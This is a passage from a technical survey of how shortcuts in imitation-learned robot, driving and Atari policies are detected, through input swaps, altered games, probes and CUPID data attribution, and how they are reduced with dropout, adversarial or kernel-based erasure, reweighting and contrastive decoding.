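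Detecting a shortcut therefore requires inputs that the demonstrator never produced. Researchers get them by letting the policy act, altering one of its inputs, pushing it off its usual route or changing the environment. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest by how much a failure suggests a shortcut, but altering a single input is the best way to find out which input is responsible.

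### Offline error against rollout success

The easiest test is to train two policies on the same demonstrations, one with the suspect input and one without it, and compare them. Sometimes the policy with the suspect input has lower held-out error but does worse in rollouts, as in de Haan and colleagues' Pong experiment. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but so would demonstrations that cover the larger input space thinly.

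Success rates are also noisy. With 20 rollouts per policy, rates of 60% and 40% differ by only 1.3 standard errors, so a reversal of that size could easily be chance.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes automatic monitors that flag failures during a rollout by looking for inconsistent behaviour and a lack of progress on the task. A check for inconsistency would probably miss many shortcuts, because a robot can pick up the wrong object smoothly every time. A check on progress could catch that error but would not identify its cause.

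### Altering one input

A more specific test changes one input and keeps the others fixed. Researchers can remove the input (for example, by blanking an image), freeze it at an earlier value, or replace it with a value from another episode. They then compare the policy's action before and after the change. If the policy's action changes but the correct action does not, the policy relies on that input in a way the task does not justify. The policy is neglecting the input if its action stays the same when the correct action changes.

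Take the arm that computes its action as 0.2·u + 0.8·v, where u is the target's side and v is the lamp's side. The target and lamp both start on the right, so u = v = 1.

| Change | Right action | Policy's action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp removed (v = 0) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Lamp swapped (v = −1) | 1 | −0.6 |
| Target swapped (u = −1) | −1 | 0.6 |

Removing the lamp slows the arm, but the arm still moves towards the target, so a test that scored only the direction of movement would miss the shortcut. Swapping the lamp sends the arm the wrong way. Each swap changes one input by 2. The action changes by 1.6 for the lamp and 0.4 for the target, and dividing by 2 gives the weights, 0.8 and 0.2. In a nonlinear network, the result would hold only near the tested values.

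Removing an input can also mislead when inputs are redundant, because the network may fall back on the remaining one. Removing either then does no harm, so neither appears to matter. Swapping one input makes the two disagree and shows which one the network follows. The timing of the change can also matter, as Lu and colleagues found when they switched policies for ten steps at a time.

### Asking for a different object

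Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a swap test on instructions in *Encoded but Not in Control*. Each scene in their simulated test, LIBERO-Object, contains six objects, and the original task always asks for the same one. They kept the scene fixed and asked for each of the other five in turn, all of which were visible, within reach and present in the training data.

They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot went for each object and, in brackets, the percentage in which it completed the task.

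| Setting | Policy | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 (11.5) | 86.5 (69.5) |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 (0.5) | 96.5 (90.9) |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 (0.0) | 98.3 (95.0) |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 (1.3) | 96.3 (84.4) |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 (5.8) | 80.8 (74.2) |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 (3.3) | 94.2 (90.8) |

A robot picking among the six objects at random would choose the requested one 17% of the time, more often than any of these policies did. With the original instructions, all four succeeded in at least 98% of simulated trials.

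The kind of failure is as informative as its frequency. Given a new pairing of scene and instruction, the policies usually carried out the old task competently, as a policy that infers its task from the scene would. In simulation, they went for neither object in at most about 2% of trials. If the new pairing had confused them, we would expect aimless movement or random choices.

### When the altered input is itself unfamiliar

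A policy can also fail a swap or removal test because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, make this point about masked and blurred images that the game could never produce. Training doesn't constrain what a network does with such an image, so a large change in its output doesn't necessarily mean that it normally relies on the altered part.

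In other experiments, for example, Jiang and colleagues replaced the nouns in each instruction with random ones, or replaced the whole instruction with a sentence made of random words, which might tell the robot to find a rusty wrench and bring it to a volcano. They then measured success at the original task. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original instructions, 96.6% with random nouns and 64.9% with random sentences.

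Most of the drop in the last figure probably comes from the strangeness of the sentence, and doesn't show that the policy needs its instructions about a third of the time. Every instruction in LIBERO-Object has the form "pick up the … and place it in the basket", so only the object's name carries information about the task, and replacing that name lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points.

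On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene does not reveal the task, success fell from 98.0% to 81.5% with random nouns and 11.7% with random sentences.

Several precautions reduce the problem:

- Swap in values that occur in the training data, so that only the combination is new.
- Work out in advance what the suspected shortcut would make the policy do, and check for that behaviour instead of counting failures.
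- Try to restore success by correcting only the suspect input, as Zhao and colleagues did with π0's height reading. An unfamiliar input could hardly explain a recovery.
- Train a second policy under the altered conditions to check that the task is still possible.

### Forcing the agent off its usual route

Some inputs are unfamiliar only because the policy never visits the states where they occur. Evaluators can put the agent in such a state with slippery ice, as in the T-Maze, or by letting another agent begin the episode. They can then compare how often the agent succeeds from that state with how often a policy that can handle it does. Without this comparison, a failure might only mean that no policy could have succeeded from there.

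Failure here shows that the policy cannot handle part of the environment it trained in. New objects or new physics cannot explain the failure, but too little practice in that part of the environment might. Combining the forced move with an input swap helps to distinguish a shortcut from a lack of practice. In the T-Maze, one could place the agent on the lower path twice, once after a green signal and once after a purple one. An agent that walks straight to the purple goal both times is ignoring the signal. If it wanders both times, lack of practice is the more likely explanation.

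### Making the game easier

Changing the environment keeps all the inputs consistent with one another, because the altered game or room generates them. But it may also make the task harder, which could lower anyone's score. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore argue for changes that leave the task equally hard or make it easier, so that added difficulty cannot explain a collapse in performance.

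*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), from an overlapping team, had introduced the tool for this. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so the tool changes values in the console's memory while a game is running. By 2025 its collection had grown from 50 variations of 16 games to more than 224 variations of 33 games.

The main example is Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. In the altered game, the opponent returns the ball and then stays still until the agent hits it back. The agent's task is unchanged, since it still has to meet the ball.

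Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with PPO on the original games and tested them on the altered ones. They also trained new agents on the altered games and had at least three people play both versions.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same agents, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
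| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

In Pong, the drop in score from 16.0 to −12.6 supports the group's earlier finding that the agents track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Agents trained on the altered game scored 18.1, which rules out the objection that the altered version is harder for PPO. The human scores add little here because the players were bad at both versions.

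An opponent that stays still while the ball approaches is unfamiliar to the agent, so the score alone does not prove that the agent was following the opponent's paddle. In the earlier work, agents also missed the ball when the opponent was hidden. Freezing the opponent and hiding it produce different images but remove the same clue, so the shortcut is the better explanation. Recording whether the agent's paddle lined up with the stationary one would be a more direct test.

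The scores of zero in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are much weaker evidence of a shortcut. PPO agents trained on those altered games also scored zero, so removing the enemies may have left no reward that an agent could reach, whatever inputs it relied on.

Blüml and colleagues repeated the Pong test with six kinds of agent. Scores fell sharply for five of them: from 19 to −15 for DQN, 18 to −15 for PPO, 5 to −13 for C51, 19 to −18 for i-DQN and 20 to −16 for M-DQN. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6. The researchers suggest that how IMPALA collects data and updates its policy may help, but they did not test this. Two versions of PPO that received masked images of the game's objects still scored 12.

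In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When all the cars were stopped, which makes the task trivial, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. In Breakout, PPO scored 391 in the original game, 413 when all the bricks were red, and 4 when the paddle and ball were red. Comparing such variations narrows down which feature the agent depends on. All of these agents had trained with sticky actions, so randomness in the controls did not prevent the failures.

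To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for another 15, and then play an altered version for 15. Scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The altered version always came last, so some of the improvement may reflect practice. Unlike the agents, the players could also adapt during play. The study is therefore better evidence that people can manage the altered games than that they do not use shortcuts.

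### What saliency maps can show

All of these tests require someone to suspect a particular input, and people often use saliency maps to find candidates. One common method blurs a small patch of an image, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image. Each repetition is a removal test, so this method also produces unfamiliar inputs.

A map can show which regions influence the network, but not how the network uses them. In Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected if the agent plays properly, but an agent that gets the ball's height from the opponent's paddle could produce the same maps.

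Atrey and colleagues examined 46 claims about agents' behaviour that earlier papers had based on saliency maps. Forty of them went beyond where the agent was "looking" to offer an explanation of what it had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested a well-known claim about Breakout, that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. In one frame, the map strongly highlighted the tunnel. In an editable version of the game, the researchers moved the tunnel by mirroring the bricks. If the agent had learned a general concept of a tunnel, the highlighting should have moved too, but the pattern did not carry over, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

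The agent may still sometimes aim at tunnels, but this shows that the original map was poor evidence for the general claim, since the agent might have learned something about one part of the screen. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by changing the game. Song and colleagues followed this order when they covered the scoreboard in Sonic.

### Information that is present but unused

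A policy that ignores its instruction may have lost that information inside the network, or may still have it and act on something else. Jiang and colleagues looked for evidence of which was happening in the policies that kept picking up the original object.

They began with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal features. For each combination of scene and instruction, they averaged the features at the instruction's words and trained a probe to identify the requested object. Accuracy was nearly perfect for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, both before and after fine-tuning. This is unsurprising because the object's name is one of the words being averaged, but it does show that the network had not erased the name from those features.

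Next they tested whether the instruction reached the part of the network that generates actions. Each refinement step in these policies passes through many layers. The researchers took the features partway through, applied the policy's own output stage to them, and obtained an intermediate prediction of the action. For a changed instruction q, they computed

D = (1/d) · ‖â_q − â_original‖²,

where â is the intermediate prediction and d is the number of values in it. The images, the robot's state and the initial noise were the same for both instructions, so only the wording could make D differ from zero.

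Naming an object that was not in the scene changed the predictions least, asking for another visible object changed them more, and a random sentence generally changed them most. The instruction therefore affects the predicted actions. But D measures only the size of a change, and the largest changes came from sentences that specified no sensible task. A policy can react to its instruction without moving closer to the requested object. The measurements also come from only one successful rollout per model.

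Other measurements were consistent with this. By an attention-based measure, instruction words supplied about 26% to 28% of the input to π0.5's action generator on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot. A small share does not by itself show that the policy ignores the instruction, since one word can be enough to choose an object. Fine-tuning also made the features at the instruction's words vary more with the scene and less with the requested object. Jiang and colleagues present these results as a description of the failure and do not claim to have found its cause.

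Causal claims about a network's interior also require interventions inside the network. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because it blocked separate routes from the instruction to the action in π0.5. Probes are more useful when they compare conditions. For example, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that a policy's record of its progress was accurate on expert histories but poor on the policy's own histories.

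### Tracing a shortcut to the demonstrations

When a policy fails, its developers need to know which demonstrations contributed to the failure. Watching the recordings may not help, because every demonstration may show the task done flawlessly. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the policy's performance would change if a given demonstration had slightly more weight in training.

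Let J be the policy's expected return, ℓ(ξ) its training loss on demonstration ξ, and ε a small extra weight on that loss. The influence of ξ is

Ψ(ξ) = dJ/dε = −∇Jᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(ξ).

The gradients ∇ are with respect to the policy's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. The product −H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(ξ) estimates how the trained parameters would change if ξ had more weight. Multiplying by ∇J gives the estimated change in return.

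Nobody can compute ∇J directly, because it depends on how the world responds to the robot. CUPID estimates it from rollouts, giving each one a return R of 1 for success and −1 for failure:

Ψ(ξ) ≈ average over rollouts of (R / T) · Σ Ψₐ.

T is the number of steps, and Ψₐ is the estimated effect of one demonstrated step on the log-probability of one action in the rollout. The sum covers every pair of one demonstrated step and one rollout step. A demonstration gets a high score if it made the actions in successful rollouts more likely and a low score if it made those in failed rollouts more likely.

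Suppose one of four rollouts succeeds. After division by T, demonstration X has an effect of 0.1 on the success and 0.2 on each failure, so its score is (0.1 − 3 × 0.2) / 4 = −0.125. Demonstration Y has an effect of 0.4 on the success and 0.1 on each failure, so its score is (0.4 − 3 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.025, and CUPID would remove X before Y.

Agia and colleagues built a task with a deliberate shortcut. A robot arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but each movement occurred more often with a different background colour. The tests used a white background, which had appeared more often with the horizontal pull. The original policy often pulled horizontally even when a book was stacked on top, and the stacked book fell. It succeeded in 44% of trials.

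CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Retraining on the rebalanced data raised success from 11 of 25 rollouts (44%) to 21 of 25 (84%), a difference of about three standard errors.

A rival method, Demo-SCORE, learned to distinguish states in failed rollouts from states in successful ones. It appeared to pick up a spurious correlation itself, attributing the failures to the stacked book, which was present whenever the robot failed in this way, instead of to the background. Methods that selected demonstrations for quality gained almost nothing because they favored the horizontal pulls, which varied less.

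CUPID can work even when every rollout fails. In another task, the robot had learned to slide a recycling bin into place, and a hidden change to the bin's weight made sliding unreliable. The original policy never succeeded. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations and favoured demonstrations of picking the bin up, which raised success to between 84% and 88%.

CUPID ranks demonstrations, but a person still has to identify the shortcut by noticing what the low-ranked ones have in common. It also needs rollouts in which the shortcut causes failures, so testing the bookshelf policy only on familiar pairings of background and movement would have revealed little. The ranking stabilized after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one, and ranking a whole dataset takes about as much compute as training the policy. CUPID also adds up the effects of demonstrations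 as if they were independent, so its predictions become less reliable as it removes more of them.

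## Removing shortcuts by changing the inputs or the training loss

Once a test has shown which input misleads a policy, developers can try to remove the shortcut using the demonstrations they already have. In the 1,000-step driving example, repeating the last action was the most accurate rule available, so longer training or a larger network would not have helped. Developers have to change the inputs or the training loss instead. Most of the methods below date from 2018 to 2023, when researchers mainly studied policies that predict one action at a time.

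### Hiding the input during training

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a driving policy for Waymo on about 60 days of recorded driving. The policy received a map-like view from above, which included a trail of the car's own positions over the last eight seconds. Human drivers slow down before a stop sign, so a network can learn to stop only when the trail shows the car is already slowing. When that network drives the car in a rollout, nothing starts the slowing, so the car never stops. To prevent this, the researchers removed the trail from half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position.

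A small calculation shows why this can work. Braking is coded as −1 and accelerating as 1. The reading of the road, r, is right 95% of the time, and the driver's previous action, p, matches the current one 98% of the time. If a policy computes w₁·r + w₂·p, the weights that minimise squared error are w₁ = 0.28 and w₂ = 0.72, so the policy repeats the previous action whenever r and p disagree. If p is zero in half of the examples, the best weights are w₁ = 0.77 and w₂ = 0.29, and the policy follows r when the two disagree.

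A larger network can get around this. Because a missing trail is easy to detect, the network can learn to use the road when the trail is missing and copy the trail otherwise. The trail is always present in deployment, so the network would still copy it. Training with failed sensors had the same limitation.

Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested used this dropout, so their experiments do not isolate its effect. Their final model behaved correctly in 20 simulated scenes with stop signs and 20 without, but it also had extra training data and extra loss terms. Later tests of dropout alone found little or no benefit. In the CARLA driving simulator, without measured speed as an input, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* reports success rates of 25.3% with history dropout and 25.7% without it. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*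 (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports 35.6 successes in 100 episodes of dense traffic with dropout and 34.1 without, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

Dropout harms the policy when it removes an input the policy needs. In the walking tasks where Wen and colleagues hid the velocities, the earlier observation was the only clue to how fast each joint was moving. History dropout cut the reward from 820 to 406 on HalfCheetah and from 592 to 283 on Walker2d. Without the earlier observation, the best prediction is an average over the actions that would suit the robot's current posture. A network that does not fully separate steps with the earlier observation from steps without it will carry some of that averaging over to steps where it can infer the velocity.

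Two gentler methods reduce this drawback. Variable-history training hides only the older observations, and GAP slows down learning from an input instead of hiding it.

### Random frame dropping

*Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar technique, but to keep agents working when a bad connection loses some of their observations. During training, its method, DeFog, drops each frame with a fixed probability and repeats the last frame that arrived and the return still to be earned at that point. It also gives the transformer the age of that frame in steps. For control tasks with continuous actions, a final training stage, usually with more frames missing, adjusts only the parts of the network that encode this age and output the action.

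On the walking robot Walker2d, with expert training data, the return barely fell when 80% of frames were missing. At that rate, the newest observation is four steps old on average. An ordinary Decision Transformer scored close to zero once more than 67% of frames were missing.

DeFog never hides past actions, because the agent always knows what it did. When the observations are out of date, those actions are the agent's most recent information. This training may therefore make a policy depend more on its past actions, which would worsen the copycat problem.

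### Learning what to discard

A network can also learn which inputs to drop. Kumawat and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *AdaCred*, added a scoring function to the layers of a transformer policy. It gives each token (a piece of input such as an image patch, an action or a reward) a probability of being kept, and a mask removes the others. After a first stage of ordinary training, the policy and the masks train together on the loss

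L = L_action + α · L_eff.

L_action is the error in predicting the recorded actions, α is a constant, and L_eff is the squared difference between the share of tokens kept and a target share.

On recordings of Atari games, pruning raised the average score from 14 to 18 in Pong and from 52 to 77 in Breakout, and left Boxing at 78. It is unclear how much the model pruned, because 75% is the share of tokens kept in the results table but the share removed in the text. In a further test on Breakout, pruning half of the image tokens alone multiplied the score by about 2.8, while pruning half of the temporal tokens alone lowered the score.

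AdaCred removes redundant inputs, which may not be the misleading ones. In the lamp example, the mask could remove either the lamp or the target without raising L_action. In the T-Maze, the mask could remove the remembered signal, which a trained agent needs only when it slips on the ice. Kumawat and Mukhopadhyay prove that removing anything with no influence on future rewards is safe. But their proof that these influences can be identified from the data assumes that the full state is visible, and their Atari scores come from the unchanged games.

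### Erasing the previous action from the features

Dropping whole frames removes useful and misleading information together. Wen and colleagues proposed a method that removes only information about the previous action. An encoder E turns the history into features e, and a decoder F turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary D, is trained to recover the previous action from the features. The encoder is trained to produce features that let the decoder predict the current action but don't let the adversary recover the previous one.

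Erasing everything about the previous action would make the features nearly useless, because the previous action and the right action have so much in common. In the driving example, braking and accelerating are equally common, so the current action a_t carries 1 bit of information. For someone who knows the previous action a_{t−1}, only 0.14 bits of uncertainty about a_t remain, since the driver switches on just 2% of steps. If the features are independent of a_{t−1}, then

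I(e; a_t) ≤ I(e; a_t | a_{t−1}) ≤ H(a_t | a_{t−1}) = 0.14 bits.

Features that carry no information about the driver's previous action could not include a perfect reading of the road. A red light means the driver is braking now, so there is a 98% chance that the driver was also braking one step ago.

The solution is to give the adversary the correct action, a_t, as well. The features then help it only if they contain information about a_{t−1} that a_t does not. A perfect reading of the road doesn't help, because it is equivalent to a_t. The 95% accurate reading doesn't help either, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to what the driver did before. A copy of the previous action does help, because it shows when the driver has just switched, which a_t alone does not.

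The full objective is

min over E, F and max over D of: L(F(e), a_t) + λ · KL − α · L(D(e, a_t), a_{t−1}),

where L is the squared prediction error and λ and α are constants. The KL term, known as an information bottleneck, penalises the encoder for every bit of information it passes on.

On the version of Hopper without velocities, this raised the reward from 293 to 1,086; the demonstrator's reward was 1,780. When the adversary did not receive the right action, the reward was only 322. Conditioning on the right action also clearly helped on Ant and HalfCheetah but made almost no difference on Walker2d or Reacher.

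Error on held-out demonstrations was also a poor guide to reward in Hopper. The policy trained with the conditional adversary and no bottleneck had about ten times the error of ordinary cloning, yet it earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293).

Adversarial erasure has worked less well on images. It lowered the number of successes from 34.1 to 31.2 in Chuang and colleagues' dense-traffic test, and the reward from 615 to 270 on HalfCheetah with camera images. Wen and colleagues themselves found no significant improvement on images. Even when the adversary fails to recover the information, the encoder may only have hidden it from that particular network, and the decoder may still be able to find it.

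### Replacing the adversary with a formula

In 2023, Seo, Hwang and colleagues, in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, kept the same condition but measured it directly. Their loss is

L = L_BC + α · HSCIC(e, a_{t−1} | a_t),

where L_BC is the ordinary behavioural-cloning loss. HSCIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion, measures how far the features and the previous action are from being independent for a given right action:

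HSCIC = ‖μ(e, a_{t−1} | a_t) − μ(e | a_t) ⊗ μ(a_{t−1} | a_t)‖².

Each μ summarises a distribution using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are. The first term describes how features and previous actions occur together, and the second describes how they would if they were independent. With a suitable kernel, the average of this quantity is zero only when the features and previous actions are conditionally independent. The training program can estimate it from a batch of examples with matrix arithmetic, so training does not need a second network that competes with the first.

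On Walker2d with two time steps of input, the kernel penalty raised the score from 53.0 to 79.8 on a 0-to-100 scale, while the adversary reached 63.1. In a separate check on Hopper, the kernel penalty reduced the measured dependence during training, but the adversary did not.

Choosing α is difficult. Seo and colleagues tried values up to a million on Walker2d, and the value that removed the most information about the past action did not give the best score. They selected α by the policies' performance in rollouts, although the method is meant for situations where rollouts are unavailable. They report that all the methods they compared are sensitive to this choice, and they do not say how to make it from demonstrations alone.

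HSCIC also takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes an alternative called CIRCE and calculates that HSCIC needs three times as many regressions as CIRCE, two of which have to be repeated for each batch.

Both kinds of erasure require the developer to know what to erase. The recordings already contain the previous action, but someone would have to label the position of a lamp. Conditioning the erasure on the right answer matters less when another input can supply the erased information. Task scrubbing could omit this condition when making the task harder to identify from the camera images because the policy still received the task in its instruction.

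### Giving more weight to changes of action

Copying pays because the demonstrator rarely changes action, so another remedy is to make those changes count for more. The method in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* begins by training a small network ψ to predict each action from the previous actions alone. Its error at each step is

APE_t = (ψ(a_{t−1}, a_{t−2}, …) − a_t)².

This error, APE_t, is large where copying could not have predicted the demonstrator's action. The policy then trains on the usual squared error, multiplied at each step by a weight that rises with APE_t. In the simplest version, the steps with the largest APE_t get weight W and the others get 1.

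In the driving example, a modest weight on switches is enough. The probability that the road reading and the last action disagree and the reading is right is 0.019. The probability that they disagree and the last action is right is 0.049. If switches have a weight of W, following the road becomes the better choice once 0.019·W exceeds 0.049, which happens when W is above about 2.6.

A very large weight creates a new mistake. The probability that both inputs indicate the driver will carry on and are right is 0.931, and the probability that both indicate this and the driver switches is 0.001. If W were more than 931, the policy would therefore minimize its loss by switching when both inputs indicate carrying on. The experiments showed a milder problem. Policies trained with a high W sometimes failed even to stay in their lane because ordinary driving counted for too little in the loss.

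In dense CARLA traffic without a speed reading, reweighting raised the success rate of policies with an image history from 25.7% to 36.8%. A policy with a single image reached 9.2%, so the history helped even without reweighting, and reweighting made it more useful. When the policies also received their speed, reweighting raised success from 33.0% to 43.4%, but a policy with one image and the speed reached 42.7%. Here, reweighting did little more than undo the harm from adding a history.

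The weights have to reflect specifically where copying past actions fails. Boosting, a standard technique that repeatedly raises the weight of examples the policy gets wrong, cut the success rate without the speed reading to 10.0%. Keyframe weighting could have the same problem if demonstrators are careless, because a random slip is as hard to predict from past actions as a response to a traffic light. The researchers mention this risk but did not encounter it.

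### Predicting the change instead of the action

Chuang and colleagues divided the policy into two networks. A memory network takes the whole history as input and learns to predict the change in action, a_t − a_{t−1}. A policy network then receives the current image and the memory network's internal features, and predicts a_t. No gradient flows back from the policy network to the memory network, so the policy's loss cannot train the memory network to store the previous action.

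The aim is for the memory features m to carry as much information as possible about the right action that the previous action does not already supply. With r_t for the change in action, the researchers prove that

I(m; a_t | a_{t−1}) ≥ H(r_t | a_{t−1}) − H(r_t | m).

The first term on the right depends only on the demonstrations, so learning to predict the change from m raises the lower bound. m may still contain information about the previous action, but that action alone no longer gives the correct prediction.

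Successes in dense traffic rose from 34.1 to 52.0 per 100 episodes, compared with 41.9 for keyframe weighting. Part of the gain came from using two networks, since successes still rose to 41.3 when the memory network predicted the action itself instead of the change. The memory network failed in every episode when it drove alone, because its features lacked information about the current scene.

The researchers also tested for copying by changing the policy's inputs. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, and replaced every past frame with the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. The ordinary policy switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases, compared with 23.0% with keyframe weighting and 16.2% with residual prediction.

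### Priming with a rough answer

A related method, PrimeNet, makes the intended solution easier to find by giving the network an additional key input. For a policy that sees a history, this input is a rough action computed from the current frame alone. It makes the evidence in the current frame more "available", in Hermann and colleagues' terms, so that it can compete with the easily recovered previous action.

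The rough action will be a poor guide if the current frame does not contain enough information to choose an action. Consistent with this, Seo and colleagues found that priming lowered the score from 68.4 to 45.5 on HalfCheetah with hidden velocities and four time steps of input.

### How the methods compare

Seo and colleagues compared their kernel penalty with the adversary, keyframe weighting, residual prediction and priming, using the same demonstrations for each. The table shows each method's scores for four simulated robots with hidden velocities and for a lane-following task in CARLA. The policies received two time steps as input for the robots and three for driving.

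| Task | Ordinary cloning | Adversary | Kernel penalty | Keyframe weights | Residual prediction | Priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32.5 | 31.9 | 42.0 | 32.0 | 20.2 | 30.0 |
| Walker2d | 53.0 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 50.0 | 15.8 | 48.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 74.1 | 78.2 | 86.4 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.5 |
| Ant | 56.3 | 51.1 | 59.6 | 54.9 | 44.1 | 51.7 |
| CARLA lane | 52.5 | 57.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 25.3 | 58.2 |

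They also ran the four robots with four time steps. The kernel penalty had the highest average in all nine settings, though on Ant with four steps it led ordinary cloning by only 0.2 points. Keyframe weighting and priming each did worse than ordinary cloning in seven settings, and residual prediction did worse in all nine.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the 52.0 successes in dense traffic. Seo and colleagues' explanation is that residual prediction never penalises the policy for depending on the previous action. The set-ups also differ, since their robot policies received joint readings instead of images and their driving policies used a fixed, pretrained image network. Each group found its own method best overall, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

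The ranking also probably doesn't apply to current diffusion policies. Torne and colleagues found that these policies made too little use of their past actions, and past-token prediction trains a policy to retain the information that erasure removes. Erasing that information from a policy that isn't copying could make it perform worse. None of these methods adds the histories that are missing from the demonstrations, and those missing histories explained more of the recent failures than copying did.

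### Dropping whole objects

The remaining methods address correlations with features of an image, such as a scoreboard or a background. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) introduced OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training to encourage a policy to attend equally to all the objects in an image.

Hiding whole objects is more effective than hiding scattered pieces. Suppose a scoreboard covers 100 patches of an image, and ordinary dropout hides each patch with probability one half. About 50 patches stay visible, which is usually enough to read the score, and the chance of hiding all 100 is negligible. If dropout hides the scoreboard as one object instead, the scoreboard is missing from half of the examples, and the network has to predict the action from something else.

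But equal attention is only a rough substitute for attention to the right things. The procedure hides the ball in Pong as often as it hides the score, so it has the same drawback as history dropout. It also cannot hide a shortcut that isn't an object, such as the camera angle that π0 relied on instead of its instruction.

### Using human gaze

*Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a driving policy that applies less dropout to the parts of the image where people look while driving than to the rest. On unseen tracks in a simulator, its success rate at overtaking was 31.5% better than with uniform dropout. It also drove 55.2% further before its first infraction, such as leaving the lane or hitting something.

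Gaze shows where the relevant information is but not how to use it. A driver looks at the car ahead to judge the distance, but a policy guided to the same place might learn to respond to that car's brake lights instead. Drivers also look at their dashboards, so gaze could direct a policy to the brake indicator that de Haan and colleagues describe. Gaze within an image also doesn't show whether the policy should rely on its previous action.

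### Comparing predictions with and without the object

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, correct a policy while it is running and leave its weights alone. At each step, the policy makes one prediction from the camera image o and another from an edited image ô, in which the object named in the task has been painted out. The robot then samples its action from

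π*(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) · (π(a | o) / π(a | ô))^α.

An action becomes more likely if the object's presence made it more likely. With α = 0, the policy is unchanged.

Suppose the target is on the right, but a policy that relies partly on a lamp gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4. With the target painted out, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. At α = 1, "left" has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.45 and "right" has 0.4 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.80, so the robot goes right 64% of the time. At α = 0.2, it goes right 45% of the time.

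To produce the edited images, an object detector finds the object in the first frame, a second model tracks it, and a third fills in the background. A diffusion policy doesn't output probabilities, so the method samples 24 actions and estimates a separate distribution for each dimension of the movement. Treating the dimensions separately could cause errors when they depend on each other. For example, if a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, combining half of one route with half of the other may lead it into the obstacle.

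The table gives average success on nine simulated tasks, with 300 trials per task.

| Policy | Ordinary (%) | With contrastive decoding (%) | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 16.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 |
| Octo | 13.8 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| π0 | 63.9 | 69.6 | 0.2 |

Performance fell on some tasks, such as closing a drawer, where Octo's success rate dropped from 31% to 21%. On six tasks with a real robot arm, the method more than doubled π0's average success rate, although at stacking cubes π0 only went from one success in 20 trials to two. Tasks also took 24% longer to complete on average.

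The formula cannot help a policy that ignores the object altogether, because the policy's two predictions are then the same, their ratio is 1, and the shortcut still determines the output. The method is therefore most useful for policies that already respond to the right object but too weakly. The edited image may also be unlike anything in the training data, which would make the second prediction unreliable for the same reason that removal tests are.

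Wu and colleagues also changed the brightness, the table's texture, the arrangement of the objects and the number of distracting objects, and the method reduced the resulting drops in performance. These are useful tests of robustness, but unlike the experiments with swapped cameras, they didn't plant a known shortcut and then reverse it, so the improvement could come from paying more attention to objects in general. The shortcut also remains in the trained weights, so it returns whenever the detector misses the object or somebody switches the correction off.

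## Removing shortcuts with new data, interventions or causal knowledge

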